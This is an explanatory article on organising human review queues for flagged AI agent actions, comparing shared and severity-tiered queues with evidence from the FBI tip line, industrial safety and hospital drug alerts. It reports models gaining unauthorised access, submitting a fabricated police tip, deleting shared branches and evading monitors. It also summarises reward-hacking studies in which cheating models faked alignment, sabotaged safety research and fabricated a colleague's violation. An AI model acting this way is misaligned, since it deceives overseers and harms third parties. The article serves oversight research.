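# Should minor policy violations and catastrophic AI agent actions share one human review queue?

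## How flagged agent actions reach a human reviewer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending data, as well as producing text. Organisations that run agents often use a monitor, an automated system that checks the agents' actions and flags any that may break a rule or cause harm. People then review some of the flagged actions. The review queue is the list of flagged actions waiting for them.

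Most flags concern minor policy violations, whose harm is small and reversible. Very few concern catastrophic actions, whose harm would be very large or irreversible. Researchers can rarely test actions that extreme, so most of their evidence comes from milder dangerous actions, such as a command that would delete someone's files. Reviewers have limited hours, and each flag they open takes time they could spend on another. Whether minor and catastrophic cases should share a queue therefore depends largely on which steps keep dangerous actions from reaching a reviewer.

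### The route of a flag

In one example from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

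In auto mode, automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. Some actions skip these checks, such as reading a file, or editing one inside the project folder, where version control keeps the old copy. A command to delete branches on a shared server must go through the monitor before it runs. A fast filter first allows or blocks the command, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a slower check reasons about whether the user authorised the command. A vague request to tidy up does not authorise a mass deletion, so the block stands, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

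Few actions reach a person. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use case and configuration.

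In both products the reviewer is the user, who sees one request at a time. A queue forms when a team is responsible for many agents at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how flags reach such a team for models that the company is still training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.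 That rule is reasonable for a handful of flags but would be demanding if applied to all of them. By October the company had four automated layers ahead of the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### Approval before an action and review afterwards

A reviewer can decide before the action runs or after it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines the first arrangement, which it calls escalation, as sending the decision to a higher authority, such as a person, and suspending the agent until an answer comes back. The flagged action can't cause harm while it waits for review, but the agent sits idle and the request interrupts the reviewer.

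Reviewing actions afterwards lets the agent keep working, which makes it the only practical choice for large volumes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing this kind of review, covered 2,493 interactions with an AI system during a lecture period, more than anyone could meaningfully have reviewed in real time. Reviewers also avoid the pressure of keeping a system waiting, but they lose direct control because they can no longer withhold or override the output.

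They may also arrive very late. In August 2026 Anthropic came across records that an earlier search for security incidents had missed. They included a case from January in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In a less serious case, an Anthropic model submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company may have known about the action for part of that time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website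 among several kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, though nobody could have counted on that in advance.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a sensible rule for choosing between the two arrangements: put human checkpoints where there is evidence that intervening can still change the outcome. It also notes that review running alongside the agent's work creates race conditions. An agent that keeps working while a flag awaits review may take three more steps that depend on the disputed one, and a rejection then comes too late to be much use. The system therefore has to specify which later actions the agent can't take until the reviewer answers.

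A reviewer opens a flag in time if their decision can still prevent or undo the harm. A flag about a scratch file can wait a week, but a reviewer may have only minutes to act on one about data leaving the company.

### Grading severity

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* breaks the seriousness of an agent's failure into factors, including two that concern the action itself, stakes and reversibility. Stakes are how bad the consequences could be. They are high for an agent that can alter critical code or handle financial data, and low for one that schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure. Deleting data, moving money and sending messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. An irreversible action can still have low stakes, such as sending a mistaken email about a lunch booking.

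Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) rates the harm of agent actions on a single scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is fully reversible and affects only the user's own workspace. Deleting rows from a live database that customers depend on scores 7. Leaking a company's entire source code scores 10, the level for company-wide, irreversible harm. The bottom of the scale matches a minor policy violation and the top matches a catastrophic action. The database deletion is harder to classify because it may take an afternoon to undo with a recent backup but may be permanent without one.

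Anthropic had a model use the scale to re-grade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It also added a second 0-to-10 scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This second score is important for a review queue because severity measures what is at stake if a flag is right, but is a weak guide to how likely the flag is to be right. For example, if a database administrator tells an agent to delete ten thousand obsolete rows, the action is severe, but a reviewer who opens the flag will find nothing wrong.

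An organisation that wants to sort its queue has to turn such scores into severity tiers, levels assigned to flags according to the harm the action could do. This sorting can go wrong in two ways, both named after mistakes in emergency medicine. Undertriage places a case in too low a tier, as when a monitor treats the branch deletion as routine tidying. Overtriage places a case in too high a tier, which can easily happen with agents' commands because harmless ones can look alarming. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes a set of 125 hand-labelled agent actions, weighted towards hard cases, in which 16 look frightening and 12 of those are benign. One of the benign ones deletes a whole folder of downloaded software packages, which the user can download again. Overtriage wastes reviewers' time, but undertriage can mean that nobody looks at a dangerous action until the damage is done, so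 organisations usually have reason to tolerate a fair amount of overtriage to avoid a little undertriage.

### The catch rate

A dangerous action can slip through at three points: the monitor may not flag it, no reviewer may open the flag in time, or a reviewer may open it and see nothing wrong. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that get past all of these points and end with a reviewer recognising the danger:

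catch rate = chance that the monitor flags the action × chance that a reviewer opens the flag in time × chance that the reviewer recognises the danger

Each chance applies only to the actions that survived the step before.

Suppose a company's monitor raises 1,000 flags a day, 2 of them for dangerous actions. The auditing budget (the reviewer time available in a given period) is enough to open 400. The monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions. The queue's order is unrelated to danger, so reviewers open on average 40% of the dangerous flags, the same share as of all flags. They recognise 80% of the dangerous actions they open. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%.

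This company's agents take about 67 dangerous actions in a 30-day month. The monitor misses 7. Reviewers don't open 36 of the 60 it flags, and they can't catch up later because the backlog would grow by 600 flags a day. They open the other 24, misjudge 5 and catch 19, or 28% of all dangerous actions. A perfect monitor would raise the catch rate only to 32%, and perfect reviewers only to 36%. Opening every flag for a dangerous action would raise it to 72%.

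| Arrangement | Flagged | Opened in time | Recognised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted queue | 90% | 40% | 80% | 29% |
| Queue sorted by severity | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Unsorted queue, with mixing that dulls attention | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |

Sorting changes the middle number. If a severity score puts 90% of the dangerous flags among the 400 that reviewers open, the catch rate is 65%. The other 10% are undertriaged, meaning the score placed them too far down the list. The last row adds an assumption of alert fatigue, which means that reviewers who read hundreds of trivial flags get worse at spotting the serious one. If alert fatigue cuts recognition from 80% to 50%, the unsorted queue catches 18%. Sorting might not cure the fatigue, and a sorted queue with 50% recognition catches about 40%.

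The assumed 80% may be too high, since paid testers in an experiment reported by Anthropic stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. One reason to expect a low catch rate is low prevalence, meaning that few of the reviewed items contain what the reviewer is looking for. In the invented company, prevalence is 0.2%, so a team that opens 400 unsorted flags a day sees a dangerous one less than once a day on average. Real prevalence can be far lower. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. When Anthropic widened its search for security incidents to 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those,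 and the search found only the four incidents the company already knew about.

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangerous actions but raises more flags, so reviewers open a smaller share of them. Anthropic measured the trade-off between misses and false flags in auto mode. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the slower check added, the system missed 17% but wrongly blocked only 0.4%. Per 10,000 harmless actions, the slower check cuts false flags from 850 to 40. If the invented company raised its monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and got 2,000 flags a day as a result, its reviewers would open 20% of them and the catch rate would fall from 29% to 15%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that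 saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that concern safety researchers.

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* similarly links the number of reviews to how well a reviewer recognizes dangers. It separates dangers that the monitor lets through from those that the monitor escalates but an overloaded reviewer misses. The simulated reviewer is reliable up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls to a floor of 20%. No human reviewers took part, so the results illustrate a mechanism but can't establish the size of the effect.

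An organisation can estimate all three factors for its own queue. To find out what the monitor misses, reviewers have to examine a sample of actions it did not flag, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. Because dangerous actions are so rare, the sample must be large or well chosen. The organisation can also run seeded tests, placing known dangerous examples in the queue to measure how often reviewers recognise the ones they open. These tests also show how long a dangerous flag waits, provided the examples go through the ordinary sorting and not straight to the top.

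### Four ways to organise the review

Organisations can arrange the work in four main ways, each aimed at a different part of the formula.

- One shared queue puts every flag in a single list for the same reviewers, and tries to protect the chance of being opened for dangerous actions that look minor, since no severity label can push them down.
- One queue sorted by severity keeps the single list but puts the highest tier first, to raise the chance that reviewers open dangerous flags in time.
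- Separate channels give potentially catastrophic actions a queue with its own entry rule and its own reviewers, to secure time for opening those flags and to improve recognition by keeping trivial ones out of sight.
- Automated review of minor violations hands the small cases to software, so that reviewers can open a larger share of the serious flags and, if alert fatigue is a real problem, recognise more of them.

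## The case for one shared queue

With a shared queue, flags don't have to be sorted by severity before a person looks at them, so none are lost to a sorting mistake. Reviewers who see everything may also connect small events that only matter in combination, and frequent minor violations may be a sign of something worse to come.

### Dangerous actions that look minor

Suppose an agent changes how long a company keeps its backups from 90 days to 1. A monitor scores the edit as minor because it is a single line that anyone can reverse, but by the next morning the system has erased three months of backups. A shared queue gives this flag the same chance of review as any other, whereas a queue sorted by severity puts it near the bottom, where an overstretched team never looks.

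That equal chance means missing more dangerous actions when reviewers can't open every flag. In the invented company with 1,000 flags a day and time to open 400, the monitor flags about 60 dangerous actions a month. If reviewers sort by severity, they open 54 of them and miss six that the score misjudged. With a shared queue, they open 24, including two or three of the misjudged six, but miss about 32 that sorting by severity would have caught. The shared queue catches more only if the severity score puts fewer than 40% of the dangerous flags among the first 400, which would make the score worse than chance.

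The argument for one shared queue is much stronger when a team can open every flag. If the company had 300 flags a day, its reviewers would see all of them, and a severity score could only change the order. An organisation running a few agents may well be able to review every flag.

The argument is also stronger if the score is consistently wrong about one kind of action. If it always rates one-line edits as harmless, dangerous one-line edits are never reviewed, and the organisation doesn't find out because nobody opens the flags that would reveal the error. An agent trying to avoid attention could also keep its actions below the threshold for review. A shared queue eventually exposes such errors, but randomly sampling the bottom of a sorted queue does too, with much less work.

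### Small events that matter together

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain why judging flags one at a time might not be enough. They applied three safety engineering methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change its code and infrastructure. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt those changes in time to prevent serious harm. They argue that this condition can develop gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

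Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish describe several controls on agents, such as restricted access and lists of permitted commands, but don't name who writes and updates the policies behind them. Code review is then the only later check, and it covers each change separately, so nobody is responsible for noticing the combined effect of many acceptable changes. The researchers worked from public documents, so they identified gaps in what companies disclose and can't tell whether the same gaps exist in practice.

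Suppose that on Monday an agent gives itself wider access to a folder than its task requires. On Tuesday another agent copies customer records into that folder, and on Wednesday a third shares the folder with an outside contractor. Each action might pass as a minor violation, but together they leak the company's customer data. A reviewer who saw all three flags would have a good chance of noticing the leak.

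Even in a shared queue, one person is unlikely to see all three flags. If reviewers open 40% of flags at random, the chance that they open all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If ten reviewers divide the work at random, the chance that the same person gets all three is 1% of that, or about 1 in 1,600. The argument about connecting events therefore depends on having either a single reviewer who reads nearly everything or a system that groups related flags. Grouping flags by folder would show one person the whole sequence, and it would work just as well if the company kept its most serious flags in another queue.

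### The FBI's tip line

The FBI ran something close to a shared queue for tips from the public. Special agents used to collect tips in dozens of regional offices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed poor information-sharing between agencies, the bureau's director, Robert Mueller, pushed for a single national call centre, according to the Miami Herald. Like a shared review queue, it was meant to stop information from getting lost between separate desks.

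The FBI's Public Access Line opened in 2012 and came to serve all 56 field offices. In the 2017 fiscal year, 98% of the complaints it received, more than 1.4 million, needed no further assessment, according to the bureau's *2017 CJIS Year in Review* (2018). Field offices would previously have handled these themselves. The bureau estimated that the line had saved them more than 203,000 hours since it opened, a little over three minutes for each of the 3.7 million complaints it had addressed.

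David Bowdich, then the FBI's deputy director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI's tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 electronic tips in 2017 with a staff of more than 160 (*Statement of David Bowdich*, 2018). That is about 4,100 calls and tips a day. If each person worked 230 eight-hour days a year, they would have had about 12 minutes for each one.

The tip line received two tips, a little over three months apart, about the man who later attacked Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. On 25 September 2017 someone in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment, posted under the attacker's real name, about becoming "a professional school shooter". The tip line sent the report to the FBI's field office in Jackson, where an agent interviewed the tipster and searched for the poster. The agent closed the lead on 11 October, believing the poster could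 not be identified. Investigators had not used legal process to seek the poster's identity from YouTube or Google, according to the Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019), from Florida's official inquiry.

On 5 January 2018, 40 days before the attacker killed 17 people, a friend of his family called the line and spoke for 13 minutes. The caller described his gun purchases, his threats and his mutilation of animals, said he might attack a school, and gave the address where he was living. The call-taker searched the FBI's databases, found the closed lead from Mississippi and consulted a supervisor. They then closed the matter as having "no lead value" and sent nothing to a field office.

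The FBI received the warning, and a person heard it in time and connected it to the earlier one. The warning was not stuck at the bottom of a sorted list. The failure came at the last step of the catch rate, recognising the danger. In a statement printed in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, the bureau acknowledged that under its protocols staff should have assessed the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami field office.

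Haste may have contributed to the FBI's mistake. The call-taker didn't ask the standard probing questions, according to a summary of an FBI briefing to Congress reported in *FBI staffers knew warnings about Nikolas Cruz were related* (Miles, 2018). Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz* describes an internal FBI report, which found that staff focused more on taking information quickly and moving to the next call than on the quality of what they collected. People might work this way on a line where 98% of tips lead nowhere. But one case can't show that volume caused the mistake, and the Florida commission could not determine why staff had closed the tip.

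The call-taker found the earlier lead by searching a database, although the lead had gone to an office in another state. Staff on a separate line for threats to life could have run the same search. Shared records made the connection possible, and an organisation can share records without using a single queue.

The FBI responded by keeping the central intake but no longer treating all tips alike. The Florida commission describes two tiers, one for general information and nuisance calls and one for calls with potential lead value, including threats to life. Software scores the summary of each call in the higher tier against a list of threat words. If a call contains one of those words but the call-taker decides it has no lead value, a supervisory agent must review it before anyone closes it. A quality team also reviews every call about a threat to life or terrorism. The rule about threat words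 gives some calls that staff have misjudged a second review, which is the protection a shared queue is supposed to offer.

The bureau also added staff. By March 2018 it had doubled the number of special agents supervising the review of tips, according to Bowdich's testimony. In November it planned to hire at least 62 more staff, WLRN reported in *FBI Will Upgrade Tipline, Add Staff After Missing Warnings About Parkland School* (2018). The line became the National Threat Operations Center, where each examiner works with eight to ten others and a supervisory agent, according to HSToday. By September 2024 it was receiving about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, the bureau told The Washington Times (2024). These changes show what the FBI concluded from its failure, but they are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in how many threats it catches would be.

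Later official reviews found that tips could also be mishandled after intake. DOJ OIG (2020), an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, examined how the FBI assessed possible violent extremists. In 2017, FBI field offices had reviewed three years of their own work on terrorism tips and found problems in 6% of cases, many of which went more than a year without follow-up, according to the Daily Herald. DOJ OIG (2024) examined the FBI's handling of tips about sexual offences against children. In a sample of 327 incidents, the auditors identified 42 that needed immediate attention, according to Axios' *FBI still failing to properly handle child sex abuse cases, watchdog says* (2024). The problems included missing investigations and poor sharing of tips between field offices, even though poor information sharing had been one of the reasons for creating a central intake.

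### Minor accidents and fatal ones

The argument that small events warn of large ones is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. On this view, if workers slip on the same wet floor 330 times, most slips will cause no injury, some will cause a bruise and one will cause a broken hip. The outcome of each slip is a matter of luck, so an employer who dries the floor prevents all three kinds.

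Many safety managers drew the broader conclusion that reducing minor accidents of any kind would reduce deaths in proportion. If AI agents worked the same way, an organisation that halved its agents' minor policy violations could expect to halve their catastrophic actions.

In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), safety consultant Fred Manuele disputed both Heinrich's evidence and his conclusion. Nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are not available, and Heinrich changed his description of the accidents behind it between editions. Manuele also cited American workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims under $2,000 fell by 34% but those above $50,000 fell by only 7%. If minor and major injuries had the same causes in fixed proportions, the two declines should have been much closer.

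Minor and serious accidents can share causes even if they don't occur in a fixed ratio. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf made this distinction in *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation* (2004) and tested for shared causes in reports from British railways. They found that most types of cause appeared in similar proportions among near misses and more serious events. This gives some support for learning from small events, at least within one industry where people do similar work with similar equipment.

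Later research on fatal accidents narrowed down which small events are informative. Thomas Krause and Glenn Murray described a study of seven large companies in *On the Prevention of Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2012). Only about a fifth of the recorded injuries could plausibly have been fatal or life-changing if circumstances had been slightly different. These tended to come from particular kinds of work, such as work at height or near moving vehicles. A paper cut and a short fall from scaffolding may both be recorded as minor injuries, but only the fall helps much in estimating the risk of a death.

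The same reasoning suggests which minor violations by agents deserve attention. An agent that deletes the wrong test folder has done little harm, but the same mistake in a live system could destroy a customer database. An agent that ignores a rule about formatting its notes has also committed a minor violation, but that mistake seems unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. A single queue that treats all flags alike doesn't separate these cases. A useful warning system would pick out the first kind based on the harm the same action could have done elsewhere.

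### Texas City

The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows that a count of minor events can be badly misleading. On 23 March, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP commissioned an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In its January 2007 report, the Baker Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns events such as falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety means preventing hazardous materials from leaking, burning or exploding. The panel found that BP had mistakenly treated improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The drop in everyday injuries was a real achievement,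 but it gave little information about the chance of an explosion.

Other small events would have been a better guide. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. These releases involved the same hazard that later killed 15 people, but because none had caused a disaster, a list ranked by actual harm would have put them below a broken wrist.

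This is evidence for studying minor events and against relying on their total number. It also supports part of the case for a shared queue, since ranking events by the harm they happened to cause can hide the most important warnings. But BP needed someone who understood process safety to notice the repeated vapour releases and have the authority to act on them, and putting the releases in one list with sprained ankles wouldn't have provided that.

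### When AI models learn to cheat

Minor and serious misbehaviour in an AI model could have a common cause inside the model. Minor violations would then be more useful as warnings than they are in a refinery, where a sprained ankle and a leaking valve may be unrelated. The best evidence for a common cause comes from research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a training task by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded. For example, it may write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

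In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores, on coding tasks that allowed cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to fake agreement with their training goals, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

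Jose and Stastny then rebuilt the experiment with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail. They also gave the model hints about ways to cheat. They repeated the training five times. For comparison, they trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed.

Jose and Stastny then looked for misbehaviour unrelated to coding tests. An automated auditor held conversations with each model, based on 101 scenarios, and another program scored the model on eight kinds of misbehaviour. They also ran two staged workplace scenarios 100 times each. One tested whether the model would try to stop its employer from introducing a monitoring system. In the other, the model could fabricate a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. They averaged all ten results to get an overall misalignment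 score from 0 to 1.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores rose as they learned to cheat, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 across the five runs. Scores did not rise in this way for models that never learned to cheat. This demonstrates fairly directly that learning one limited kind of misconduct can make a model more likely to commit others.

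Jose and Stastny trained other models with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned it, which complicates the use of cheating as a warning. Anthropic's researchers had reported the same effect, which they call inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to treat itself as a rule-breaker.

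Jose and Stastny also tried to produce this effect before training began. They gave the model about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed cheating as helping developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke more favourably about cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs.

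| What the model received | Learned to cheat | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about cheating only | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| An instruction that cheating was acceptable | Yes | About the same as models that never cheated |
| Documents approving of cheating, then hints | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

A reviewer looking at flags for cheating would struggle to tell these models apart, because all of them cheat, though some are far more likely than others to do something worse. A sudden rise in cheating is therefore a good reason to investigate how a model was trained and test it for other misbehaviour, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

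Other work from 2026 leaves the size and reliability of these effects uncertain. Jose and Stastny describe another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. If that happens in deployed agents, a low rate of minor violations in ordinary work offers limited reassurance. A broader survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites recent evidence in describing reward hacking as highly generalisable.

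These experiments are also limited because they compare models after training, in staged scenarios where nobody can be harmed, while a review team needs to predict what deployed agents will do. They don't track whether deployed agents with more minor violations later take more catastrophic actions. The evidence supports treating some minor violations as clues about a model, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which of today's flags is dangerous.

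### Finding patterns without a shared queue

Safety research and the AI experiments both give organisations good reason to analyse minor violations for patterns. But to justify putting those violations in the same review queue as potentially catastrophic actions, organisations would also need evidence that reading both in one list helps people find the patterns or judge the serious cases.

The two jobs involve different work. For a potentially catastrophic action, a reviewer has to decide about one event, perhaps within minutes. A pattern of minor violations emerges from many events over days or weeks, and an analyst has to compare rates across agents, rule types and model versions. A day's delay matters much less for this work, and the analyst doesn't need to open every flag.

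Suppose 5% of the invented company's minor flags normally involve access to files outside the agent's task, and a new version of the model raises this to 10%. An analyst who reads a random sample of 400 flags from each version would expect to find about 20 such cases from the old version and 40 from the new one, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. In the shared queue, each of ten reviewers would open about 40 flags a day and typically find two such cases before the change and four after it, so most would have no reason to think anything had happened.

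Shared records matter more for this work than a shared queue. If every flag is labelled in the same way with the agent, model version, task and resources involved, an analyst can search all the flags, whichever team reviewed them first. A reviewer handling an urgent flag can also look up the agent's earlier minor violations, as the FBI's call-taker looked up the earlier tip. The organisation still has to decide who acts on a worrying pattern, because finding one achieves little if nobody is responsible for responding.

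A shared queue might give reviewers useful experience that a database might not. People who regularly read minor flags learn what agents normally do, which could help them spot a serious action that looks slightly odd. Specialists who see only alarming cases might lose that sense of what is normal. Rotating staff between queues could preserve some of it, but it's an empirical question whether the experience helps more than the extra volume hurts.

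An organisation could test whether a shared queue helps its own reviewers connect related flags. It could plant sets of flags that are each harmless in isolation but dangerous in combination, and compare how often reviewers connect them in a shared queue and in separate queues with searchable records. It should give both groups the same total reviewing time and search tools, or it won't know whether the queue made the difference.

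## The case for severity tiers within one queue

Sorting a single queue by severity keeps many of the advantages of a shared queue. One team still handles every flag, and the records stay together, so a reviewer can look up what an agent did last week. But potential harm and reversibility determine how soon someone opens a flag, how long it may wait, and how strongly the system presses reviewers to respond.

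### What a severity tier can control

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives a version of this advice to companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud-computing service. AWS argues that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine actions or lets high-consequence decisions through unchecked. It recommends three tiers, based on an action's impact and reversibility.

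In the lowest tier, the agent acts without asking. In the middle tier, it acts and notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait until a person explicitly approves them. For example, an agent might tidy a draft document freely, notify someone when it restarts a test server, and wait for permission before deleting a customer database. A gateway enforces the tiers before each action runs, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent following written instructions.

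AWS also specifies how approval should work. Each request should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps already taken, so the reviewer can decide quickly. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The organisation should log who decided, when and why, and watch for a backlog in the queue. These precautions are sensible, but AWS offers them as engineering advice and reports no measurements of how well they work.

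The AWS design combines a sorted queue with automated filters, which remove policy violations before people see them and leave reviewers with the ambiguous cases. An organisation could follow the advice closely and never show a clear minor violation to the people who judge dangerous actions.

Reid and colleagues, whose framework covers systems of several interacting agents, give a reason to ration reviewers' attention. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Their own three tiers rank deployments by who governs the agents rather than by severity, but they suggest a limit on what a sorted queue can do. In the simplest deployments, one organisation governs every agent. In others, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central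 authority. A company's review team can delay or block only the agents that the company controls. If a supplier's agent is causing the harm, a high severity tier gets the flag opened quickly but doesn't give the reviewer the power to stop the action.

Reviewers at the invented company from earlier open 400 flags in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. If they take flags in order of arrival, a flag about data leaving the company waits six hours when 300 others are ahead of it. If that flag goes to the front, the next free reviewer opens it in about a minute.

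Deadlines are harder to keep. The company receives 1,000 flags a day and leaves 600 unopened, so a rule that someone must open every minor flag within a week would fail in the second week at the latest. The company can promise deadlines only for the tiers it has enough staff to cover, and it must also decide what happens when a deadline passes. For an action that is waiting for approval, the safe default is usually to keep it waiting. For an action that has already run, there may be no safe default.

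The form of the alert covers everything that happens once a flag reaches a reviewer. A low-tier flag might appear in a list without a notification, while a higher-tier flag might interrupt the reviewer or require a written reason for dismissing it. At the highest tier, the system might block the action even if the reviewer would allow it.

### Two hospitals and one set of drug warnings

Hospitals have matched the form of an alert to its severity for more than twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks it against the patient's other medicines and warns the doctor of any that could interact badly with it. The doctor can then withdraw the order or override the warning. The software logs each response, so researchers can count how often doctors heed the warnings.

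The parallel with agent review is imperfect. A doctor who receives a drug warning has to reconsider their own decision, whereas someone reviewing an agent's action has less reason to defend it. Acceptance is also a rough measure of good judgement, because a doctor may be right to override a warning when the ward will monitor the patient closely and the patient needs both drugs.

The best-known comparison is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which examined the alert logs of two academic medical centres from February 2004 to February 2005. Both centres used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

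| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with tiers had 100% acceptance of its most severe alerts because it used a hard stop, so the software would not let the order through. Acceptance would have been 100% even if no doctor had read the warning. The figure shows that a block works, but we can't tell from it whether a severity label made anyone more attentive.

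The 34% is more informative, because it means that doctors at the hospital without tiers overrode about two-thirds of the warnings that the other hospital considered too dangerous to override. Some of those doctors may have had good reasons, and a hard stop would have blocked their orders too.

Moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted about 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide that appears to describe the same comparison, gives the second figure as 11%, which makes little difference. With tens of thousands of alerts, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

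It is much less clear that the labels caused it. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a three-level design until 2015, in which doctors had to give a reason for overriding a second-level alert, while third-level alerts only provided information. If the hospital with tiers used similar rules, its tiers also reduced interruptions, since the least serious alerts no longer required a response, and made second-level alerts slightly harder to override. The extra effort might have led some doctors to reconsider and others to comply just to avoid it.

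The slide gives the first explanation, that fewer interruptions reduced alert fatigue and so raised acceptance. That is plausible, but the study can't separate it from the others, because it compared two hospitals with different staff, patients and ordering software and didn't assign the tiers at random. The results also cover only what doctors did with their orders, not what happened to their patients.

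For a team reviewing agents, the evidence from the two hospitals supports combining three measures, which are refusing the worst actions, asking reviewers for a reason before they dismiss serious flags, and stopping minor flags from interrupting anyone. It offers little support for adding a red or yellow label to an otherwise unchanged list.

### Switching off the middle tier

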